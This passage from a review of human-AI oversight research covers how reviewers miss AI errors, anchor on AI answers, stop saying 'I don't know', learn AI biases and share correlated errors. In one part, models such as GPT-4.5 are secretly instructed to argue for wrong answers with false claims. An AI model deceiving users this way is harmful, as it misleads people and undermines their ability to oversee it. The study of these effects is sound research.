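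d′ is also unstable when a test contains few errors. If a reviewer catches all three errors in a test, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, giving 3.5/4 = 0.875. If the reviewer had caught only two, H would be 0.667 without any correction. That one answer changes d′ by about 0.72, which is more than the unaided reviewer's whole d′ in the example. *Interacting with fallible AI* instead estimates a range of plausible values for each person, which shows the uncertainty but can't remove it.

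Researchers therefore have to compromise on the error rate. A realistic rate leaves few errors to analyse, while a high one gives better statistics but probably makes people more watchful than they would be at work. People probably catch a smaller share of errors from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time than they do in experiments where a quarter or half of the AI's answers are wrong.

### From experiments to real reviewing

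All these measures require someone to decide which outputs are wrong, and as with the New Zealand vote count, that decision can depend on the standard used. For disputed territories or political summaries, there may be no standard that all sides accept. Experimenters tend to avoid this problem by choosing questions with clear answers, so the evidence on missed errors is much better for wrong facts than for slant.

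When there are too many outputs for people to check, researchers often use another AI to judge which are wrong. Its mistakes distort the results most when real errors are rare. Suppose 2 claims in 100 are wrong, and the AI scorer identifies both but also marks 5% of the correct claims as wrong. About 7 claims then count as wrong, though 5 of them are correct. A reviewer who catches 55% of true errors and flags 30% of correct claims would appear to catch only 37% of errors. Having people check a random sample of the scorer's verdicts would reveal the problem if the sample included enough claims it marked as wrong.

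The participants are another concern. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Many of the tasks had little to do with their expertise. Professionals do not always do better, though. Kokje and colleagues cite evidence that trained forensic examiners are better than the general population at matching faces, but that passport officers are not necessarily better. Incentives may matter as much as skill. Mistakes in most experiments have no consequences, which could make participants more careless than professionals, but participants also do not face the deadlines and long shifts that make professionals careless.

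Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI, and others used older programs that output a label such as "genuine" or "fake". Findings about how people treat a second opinion may still apply to current models, but the catch rates are less likely to, because newer models make different mistakes and can give fluent explanations for them.

Missed errors are also harder to measure with chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. A user may take one sentence from an answer, reject another and adopt the framing of a third without noticing. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the AI's wording survives in the final text, how its influence develops over the conversation and whether users open the cited sources. These measures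 suit real use better than a switch rate, but they are only indirect signs of a missed error, because a user may keep every word of a draft after checking it thoroughly, or open a source without reading the relevant passage.

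## How an AI answer changes a reviewer's judgement

Suppose a reviewer has to confirm how many members voted for the New Zealand marriage bill and doesn't know the number. They can look it up, guess, or leave the claim unapproved. If an AI assistant first shows them "78", their own estimate may stay close to that number, which psychologists call anchoring. The question also looks answered, so "I don't know" becomes a less natural reply. They may feel surer and have less reason to look for another figure. Researchers have measured each of these changes, but mostly in separate experiments, so it is still an inference that one leads to the next.

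### Anchoring and the search for alternatives

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions shift judgements that have no single right answer. The study recruited 410 people to label quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The suggestions moved these majority labels towards the model's. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they mostly reported more confidence in their work.

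The researchers then used the labels as ground truth to score the model that had suggested them, and its measured performance rose. An evaluation can therefore overstate a model's performance if the people who labelled the data saw the model's answers first.

Anchoring is only one explanation for the measured shift in labels. Anchoring is a pull towards a starting value even when that value carries no information, but these suggestions may have been informative. Someone who overlooked a theme might reasonably add it after seeing it suggested. Including some randomly chosen labels among the suggestions would help to distinguish anchoring from reasonable use of the suggestions.

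Browsing records suggest that people rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many Google results pages. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites research in which users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% without one. The summaries may not be the cause of this difference, because Google may show them more often for simple questions that need no further reading.

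*The Rise of AI Search* describes two randomised experiments that give better evidence of cause. People using AI search tools spent half as long on a task and made fewer queries than people using ordinary search, and were about as accurate when the model was right. This is a clear benefit for quick factual questions. However, the figures don't show how often one more query would have found a source that contradicted the AI, which is what matters for catching errors.

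### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write about such details, so a model trained mostly on text is likely to get them wrong. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, and it was wrong almost every time. Participants never saw the model's name and could always decline to answer.

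In Study 1a, with 314 people, a randomly chosen group could send each question to the AI before answering. The share of "I don't know" responses was 36% without AI and 6% with it. The AI had failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b, with 310 people, used stored AI answers from Study 1a. The share was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The next three studies tested whether money would make people more careful. For some participants, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. In Study 2 (812 people), participants also rated their confidence after every question. Study 3 (843 people) dropped these ratings because they might have encouraged guessing, and repeated the payment rule with each question. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does on many search pages.

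| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake in Study 2, wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% with the AI. Of those 34 percentage points, 16 came from fewer "I don't know" responses and 18 from fewer correct answers, so some people must have given a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. Even so, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

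Unrequested advice had much the same effect as advice that people chose to see. In Study 4, people almost stopped answering "I don't know", even though they hadn't asked the AI anything.

Financial incentives helped a little. They reduced the number of questions on which people sought advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. They also raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points among people with AI in all three studies, but among people without AI they raised it only in Study 2. Participants in Study 4 couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so the gain there must have come from ignoring or rejecting it more often. Even with incentives, the average person in Study 3 would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI under the payment rule, compared with about 3 cents without it.

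Marcoccia and colleagues had stated in advance that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The results did not support the predicted weakening. In Study 3, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). Studies 2 and 4 showed no significant difference either. The researchers conclude that AI and money act largely independently.

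That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The 95% confidence interval for Study 3 runs from a weakening of about 11 points to a strengthening of about 5, so a moderate weakening remains possible. The result also depends on whether the effect is measured in points or proportionally. Money had a larger proportional effect on people who had AI, raising the share from 1.7% to 7.8%, while the share among people without AI rose by less than a third.

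### Whether following the advice was reasonable

Following an AI's answer makes sense if the AI is usually right, and stronger models answered most of these questions correctly. On 9 July 2026, the researchers gave three of them the six questions. By the study's answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three right, and its answer to a fourth, about the figurehead of a pirate ship in the Asterix stories, was that the design varies from book to book. None of them correctly identified Monica's car, a Toyota Aygo. Participants who assumed the unnamed assistant was a leading model had good reason to expect correct answers, and an average confidence of 76 would have been about right.

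Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people can know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants received no information about the AI's accuracy and could test it only against their own memory of the films. Even with money at stake, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought the AI more than 50% likely to be right.

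The scoring may also exaggerate the change in judgement, because the researchers counted blank responses and random typing, as well as "I don't know", as suspending judgement. Some blanks in a low-paid film quiz probably reflect a lack of effort, and unmotivated participants who see an AI answer can easily type that instead.

The researchers assigned access to the answers at random, so the design still shows that access caused the changes. The scores also show how little people's own knowledge protected them from wrong answers. One of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle, matched the answer key, and another would have passed if a participant shortened "white uniforms with dark blue trim" to "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored roughly 6% to 11%. People with AI and no money at stake scored 7% to 11%, which is what near-total copying would produce, whereas people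 without AI got more than a quarter right.

A reviewer can therefore follow a reasonable policy and still catch only a very small share of the AI's wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, reviewers will be right more often overall, but they may be no better at noticing the occasional wrong answer.

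### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, January 2026) reports experiments in which 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. It was right about half the time, so Shaw and Nave could compare the benefits of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

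The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, and was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

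Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. In 19.7%, people overrode the chatbot and reached the right answer, which was classed as offloading. In the remaining cases, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong.

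This classification infers a mental process from an outcome. Someone might accept a wrong answer after thinking hard about the chatbot's explanation and finding it convincing. People also often reach the same wrong answers unaided, and more than half of the answers given without the chatbot were wrong, so many of those who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of harm. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, the fall implies a loss of about 27 percentage points on those puzzles. That is a large loss, but much smaller than the 80% rate at which people followed wrong answers.

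Access to the chatbot also helped on average. When half of its answers were wrong, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, more than those who worked alone. If people kept following it at the same rates, access would raise accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational and may be the best policy when a system is more accurate than its user.

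Their second experiment, with 485 people, gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right, at 71.3% when it was and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they had asked for, while the control group rejected 20.0%. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 45.5% with incentives and feedback, compared with 30.7% without them.

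However, the same incentives and feedback raised unaided accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong chatbot advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the control group and 19 in the group given incentives and feedback. Each person solved only one puzzle unaided, so the increase from 12 to 19 points could easily be chance. People reasoned better in general, but the results don't show that wrong advice harmed their accuracy any less.

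AI answers do not always make people more confident. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with help from an assistant that, for some of them, began giving wrong answers without warning in the last round. Accuracy then fell to around 20% when people had not watched the relevant part, yet confidence was about the same with and without AI. Across the experiments, a more consistent finding is that people do not become noticeably less confident when the AI is wrong. Confidence may have risen so much on the film questions partly because it was so low without AI.

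People do not always defer to AI advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. They abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on the wrong answer.

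These teams started with their own answers, and the car buyers could inspect the listing, while most people in the film experiments had little information to judge by. People with independent evidence are probably harder to sway, but this is an inference from comparing quite different studies.

### Checking an agent's work

Most reviewing is more complex than answering a quiz question. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues examined how people oversee AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when little was at stake, when time was short or when the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only later. One recalled becoming more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

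The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

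In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but their extra checks often could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

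In 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40, participants tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They missed what it meant in 5 of the 35, even though the evidence on the screen was clear. They recognised it in the other 30 and fixed the defect in 26. The other two fixes came about in other ways.

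Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking would catch more. Programming skill may help, since beginners fixed 17% of defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

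The share also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. Their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from only six people.

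Every participant worked with the agent, so the study can't show that AI caused the misses. Programmers might overlook the same defects in a colleague's code. The study is still useful because, unlike the film and puzzle experiments, it records what reviewers do between receiving an output and approving it.

### The Epistemia thesis

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* offers a general explanation for uncritical acceptance of AI answers. Two of its three authors, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, also worked on the film experiments. The paper argues that a search engine returns documents and leaves users to judge them, while a language model returns one finished answer that hides disagreements between the sources. People treat fluent, confident speech as a sign of accuracy, which is a fairly good rule with human speakers. With a model, it leads to Epistemia,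 the feeling of knowing something without having weighed any evidence.

Automation bias shows up as errors, whereas in Epistemia the failure is skipping the evaluation, even if the answer is right. Suppose a reviewer approves "80" as the number of votes because the sentence sounds authoritative. The figure is correct, so an experiment on automation bias would record a success, even though the reviewer did not validate it. This distinction is more useful than one based on whether a machine can deserve trust.

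It also makes the thesis hard to test, because a skipped evaluation can't be detected when the answer is right. The film experiments do support its claim that a ready answer makes people less willing to suspend judgement. The confidence ratings for films and puzzles support its claim about a feeling of knowing, but the ratings for videos do not.

None of these experiments isolates fluency as the cause. The advice in the film studies was always fluent, and people may have followed it because they believed the AI was knowledgeable, or because copying was easy. A direct test would give some people a wrong answer as a single word and others the same answer in a polished paragraph. Another group could receive the answer from a person, to show whether it matters that the source is an AI.

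The claim that people skip evaluation even when the AI is right is also largely untested. Shaw and Nave included right answers but recorded people's answers, not how they reached them. The coding study did record checks. Most participants made some, though their evaluation was often poor, so "plausibility replaces evaluation" describes them only loosely.

The thesis also attributes the problem to how language models work, not to a "psychological quirk". But the payments in the film experiments changed how people used identical advice, so the user's motivation must be part of the explanation. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to the thesis, accepts its warning but argues that it rests on the wrong comparison between human and machine judgement. Experiments on users can't settle that dispute because they measure people's behaviour, not what happens inside a model.

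According to the thesis, a language model can't suspend judgement and must always produce an answer, and Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that users may pick up this habit. Yet some current models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, usually abstain when they don't know a fact. Under the thesis, a model's "I don't know" is only wording, with no real uncertainty behind it. Even if that is true, a reviewer who reads it has no answer to copy. None of these experiments deliberately gave participants an assistant that abstained, so they don't show whether one would make people more willing to suspend judgement.

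## Why experience often fails to correct trust

In the film and puzzle experiments, people used an unfamiliar assistant for a few minutes. A reviewer who works with the same assistant for months could learn which answers to doubt, but only if its mistakes become visible, and systematic ones often don't.

### What learning requires

To learn how reliable an assistant is, a reviewer has to see many of its answers and find out which were right, soon enough to connect each outcome with its answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) adds that the cases need recognisable features that predict the outcome. Noisy feedback also makes learning harder.

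When errors are rare, people must check many answers to learn how often they occur. If an assistant is wrong with probability e, the chance that n checked answers are all right is (1 − e)^n. For an error rate of 10% and 30 answers, this is about 4%. A reviewer who has checked 30 answers without finding a mistake can therefore reasonably rule out an error rate of 10% or more. But an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would produce the same result about one time in five. Ruling out an error rate of 2% with similar confidence would take 149 correct answers in a row.

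This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer learns the truth each time, but when the bias is systematic, the check itself can fail. In the New Zealand marriage bill example, a colleague who looked up "78" and found the blog post would have counted the answer as correct. Suppose an assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and for 6 of these the first source the reviewer finds repeats the mistake. The reviewer will count 4 errors, and more checking of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong error rate. Random errors are less likely to be confirmed this way, because few web pages will happen to contain the same mistake.

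Sometimes advice has no clear outcome. If a 70-year-old tries the nasal spray on an AI's advice and feels better a month later, the spray may have worked or the pollen season may have ended. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that the results of financial and dietary advice appear late and that a failed job application has many possible causes. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

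People can learn well when they find out how their decisions turned out. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with AI systems whose stated confidence was too high, too low, or higher when they were less accurate. Participants' accuracy and calibration improved over repeated trials in every condition, including the last. Most experiments don't provide this feedback. *Human learning* cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making, only 6 of which told participants the outcomes of their decisions.

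### Assistants that are always right or always wrong

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested how much an assistant's track record matters. Participants first answered 30 tricky two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary.

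On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one never did, and a "mixed" one did half the time. On the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often participants adopted its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% adopted the helpful assistant's answer, 80% the mixed one's and 61% the unhelpful one's. In Experiment 2, another 128 students received no feedback, and the shares were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how often students adopted the assistant's last answer. The last question in both experiments was one the student felt unsure about, which made it easier for the assistant to change their mind.

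Experiment 3 was a harder test of persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question repeated the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a static hint, one line that named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer.

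| | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had been right. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it doesn't show that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive. Students didn't need a conversation to learn from feedback, since it also affected how much they relied on the hints. This suggests that they were mainly learning whether a source was worth following.

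Each student in the 67% gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so the figure is hardly a success. Feedback had correctly taught them that the assistant was reliable, and this apparently made them more vulnerable to its first mistake than students who had received no feedback. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned that an assistant is usually right can catch a smaller share of its errors, even though their trust is well founded.

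Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI, lose it after seeing errors, and show little sign of gaining it from seeing successes. This fits the first two experiments, where reliance on the helpful assistant was already close to its maximum. But in Experiment 3, where there was more room for an increase, reliance on the helpful assistant was 29 percentage points higher with feedback than without. A good record can probably build trust when people start out confident in their own answer.

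The design also made it unusually hard to learn without feedback. The researchers chose two early questions that each student had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. An assistant that was always right therefore agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, and so did one that was always wrong. Students could tell the two apart only by the quality of their arguments. The researchers chose this design because people in earlier studies may have judged advisers by whether they agreed with what those people already knew. Outside the laboratory, people's confident beliefs are probably right more than half the time, so users should learn somewhat more from disagreements than these students did.

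The arguments gave students some indication of whether an answer was true. In the no-feedback conversations of Experiment 3, students accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones on the early questions where the assistant disagreed with them. Yet those who had heard four false arguments were no more sceptical of the assistant at the end. They seem to have rejected individual claims without drawing a conclusion about the assistant.

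People may not change their behaviour even when their opinion of an AI changes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: a person's belief about the AI doesn't change, it changes too little, or it changes but the person relies on the AI as before. Something like the third happened in Experiment 1, where students rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still followed it on the last question.

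### Human advisers and the limits of the experiments

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, so they don't measure how often people changed their answers. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

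The human advisers were other participants, not experts. The researchers told them which answer to defend, whether or not they believed it, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 argues more persuasively than a layperson, but not that people would trust it more than a knowledgeable colleague.

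The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from the first three experiments, whose participants were psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Nobody paid them for correct answers, and they had only five short conversations in one sitting, which is little experience compared with months of use. Knowing more about the subject may not help much, since students who rated their own expertise higher were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

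The assistants in these experiments were also unusual because they had instructions to win an argument. An ordinary AI error is unintentional, and the model may drop it when a user objects, which could make it easier to resist. But many ordinary errors appear in a summary or a draft, where no one argues about them and the reader has less reason to become suspicious.

### Keeping a bias after the AI is gone

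People who don't find out the right answers may use the AI's answers to judge what is right. They can then learn its mistakes and repeat them when working without it.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used the task with dark and light cells described earlier. Participants learned a simple rule, for example that samples with more dark than light cells showed a fictitious disease. A simulated AI gave correct advice on every pattern except one, with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong. In one experiment, participants who saw the AI's advice misclassified that pattern 35% of the time, compared with 6% for those who didn't. After the researchers switched the AI off, the first group still misclassified it 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the second. In another experiment, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards,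 although about 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on advice, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. In support of the second explanation, people who had used the AI were more likely to classify samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its bias, even though the AI had never classified such samples.

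*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that an AI's influence on people's judgements can build up gradually. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. A program trained on slightly biased human judgements answered "more sad" 65% of the time, although the correct share was 50%. New participants judged each group before seeing the program's answer, so they could not copy it. Their share of "more sad" answers still rose from 50% before they saw any of the program's answers to 61% in the last block of trials.

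The same process can also improve judgement. In a task with moving dots, a biased program made people's estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. The two effects were about the same size, but participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot note that learning from an AI is rational if people believe it has better judgement than they do. But people may not notice when they are learning a bias.

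### Three experiments on warnings

If people pick up a bias because they trust the AI too much, a warning might protect them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by the same two researchers as the 2023 study, tested this with much the same task. Participants classified 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60, and those 10 all had the same proportions of dark and light cells.

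In Experiment 1, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or received no figure. In Experiment 2, 198 people recruited online saw either a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, or no warning. Experiment 3, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group that never had the AI's advice. The table shows how often participants misclassified the pattern on which the AI was wrong. (The figures for Experiment 2 are averages over two versions of the task.)

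| | AI on | After AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The researchers recommend emphasising an AI's error rate over its accuracy, but Experiment 1 only weakly supports this. The "20% wrong" group did better than the group given no figure in the second half of the AI phase. It did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group at any point, and no groups differed significantly once the AI was off.

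The general warning reduced errors in Experiment 2, but in Experiment 3 people who had seen it followed the wrong advice almost as often as those who hadn't. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never had its advice, while the warned group no longer did. The researchers conclude that the warning reduced later imitation of the AI, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups (15% and 24%) was not significant. Experiment 2 showed a gap in the same direction, so the warning probably has some lasting benefit, though its size is uncertain. The whole task took about 13 or 14 minutes, so the benefit was tested over only a few minutes.

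Experience with the AI made some people less careful. In Experiment 3, errors on the misleading pattern increased from the first half of the AI phase to the second in both groups that had its advice. The same happened in Experiment 1 among students who had received no figure. Those students later estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17%. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed did not stop them from following many of the wrong ones. A general warning has the same weakness, because it doesn't tell people which recommendations to doubt.

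### Distrust of good advice

A stronger warning might make people reject more wrong advice, but it could also make them reject more correct advice. These experiments were poorly suited to detecting the second effect because the task was easy enough for people to do alone, so someone who ignored correct advice would usually still get the right answer. The researchers urge caution and cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

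In harder tasks, ignoring good advice leads to mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. AI guidance improved their decisions overall, but they disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. In 9% of the decision changes, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners did this more often, possibly because they preferred their own judgement.

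Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may reject it even when it outperforms human judgement, and they can lose more trust in an algorithm than in a person after the same error. Later research has found more varied reactions. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* concludes that resistance to AI advice is neither universal nor stable. It depends on factors such as the task and the user's expertise, and giving users even a little control over an imperfect algorithm can reduce it.

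Some of what looks like aversion may be ordinary caution. In the two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people generally took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a person. A statistical model of their decisions suggested that they wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. They agreed less with AI advice on difficult cases in only one of the experiments.

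People can trust an adviser highly at first and still react harshly to its errors. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people followed GPT-5 more readily than a human adviser from the start. On the last question, they adopted its answer 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, but only 55% if it had been right on two. For human advisers, the shares were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A mixed record seems to have reduced reliance on the AI far more than reliance on human advisers.

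People can react only to errors they notice. Suppose one assistant makes 3 obvious errors in 100 answers, while another makes 10 but the reviewer notices only 1. A reviewer who learns carefully from experience will trust the second assistant more.

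## When reviewers and models make the same mistakes

A second check helps only if the second checker can catch errors that the first one missed. If two colleagues look up the vote on the New Zealand marriage bill and both find the blog post, they will agree on 78, and the second search will add nothing. The same is true if the second checker is an AI model that learned the figure from that blog post, or a person who has just read the model's answer.

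### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose one checker approves 10% of false claims and another approves 5%. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for errors that are related:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. With ρ = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.065, and the overlap rises to about 2.5%, five times the independent figure. The overlap can't exceed 5%, the better checker's error rate. It reaches that limit when ρ is about 0.69, so even at a correlation well below 1, the other checker can share all of the better checker's errors.

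Disagreement between the two exposes this share of the better checker's errors:

share exposed = 1 − P(both wrong) / min(p₁, p₂)

In the example, this is 90% if the errors are independent, 51% if ρ is 0.3, and 0% at the limit. A less accurate checker can therefore be the better second opinion. If it approved 15% of false claims but its errors were independent of the first checker's, the overlap would be 1.5% instead of 2.5%.

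A useful second checker must not only make independent errors but also do better than chance on the claims that the first one gets wrong. Flipping a coin would produce independent errors, but it would flag half of the claims the first checker approved, whether they were true or false. Someone also has to decide which checker to believe when they disagree.

### How help from a model changes people's errors

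In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a comparison of people working with and without a model's help, in which 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out a task, and others asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a statement about a culture was true. They chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so errors were more common than in most everyday use. Three people answered each question without help, and three answered it with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

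For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked up to three candidate answers and gave a short reason for each. Raters saw the answers and reasons in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers in which it had high confidence, and left the rest to the person.

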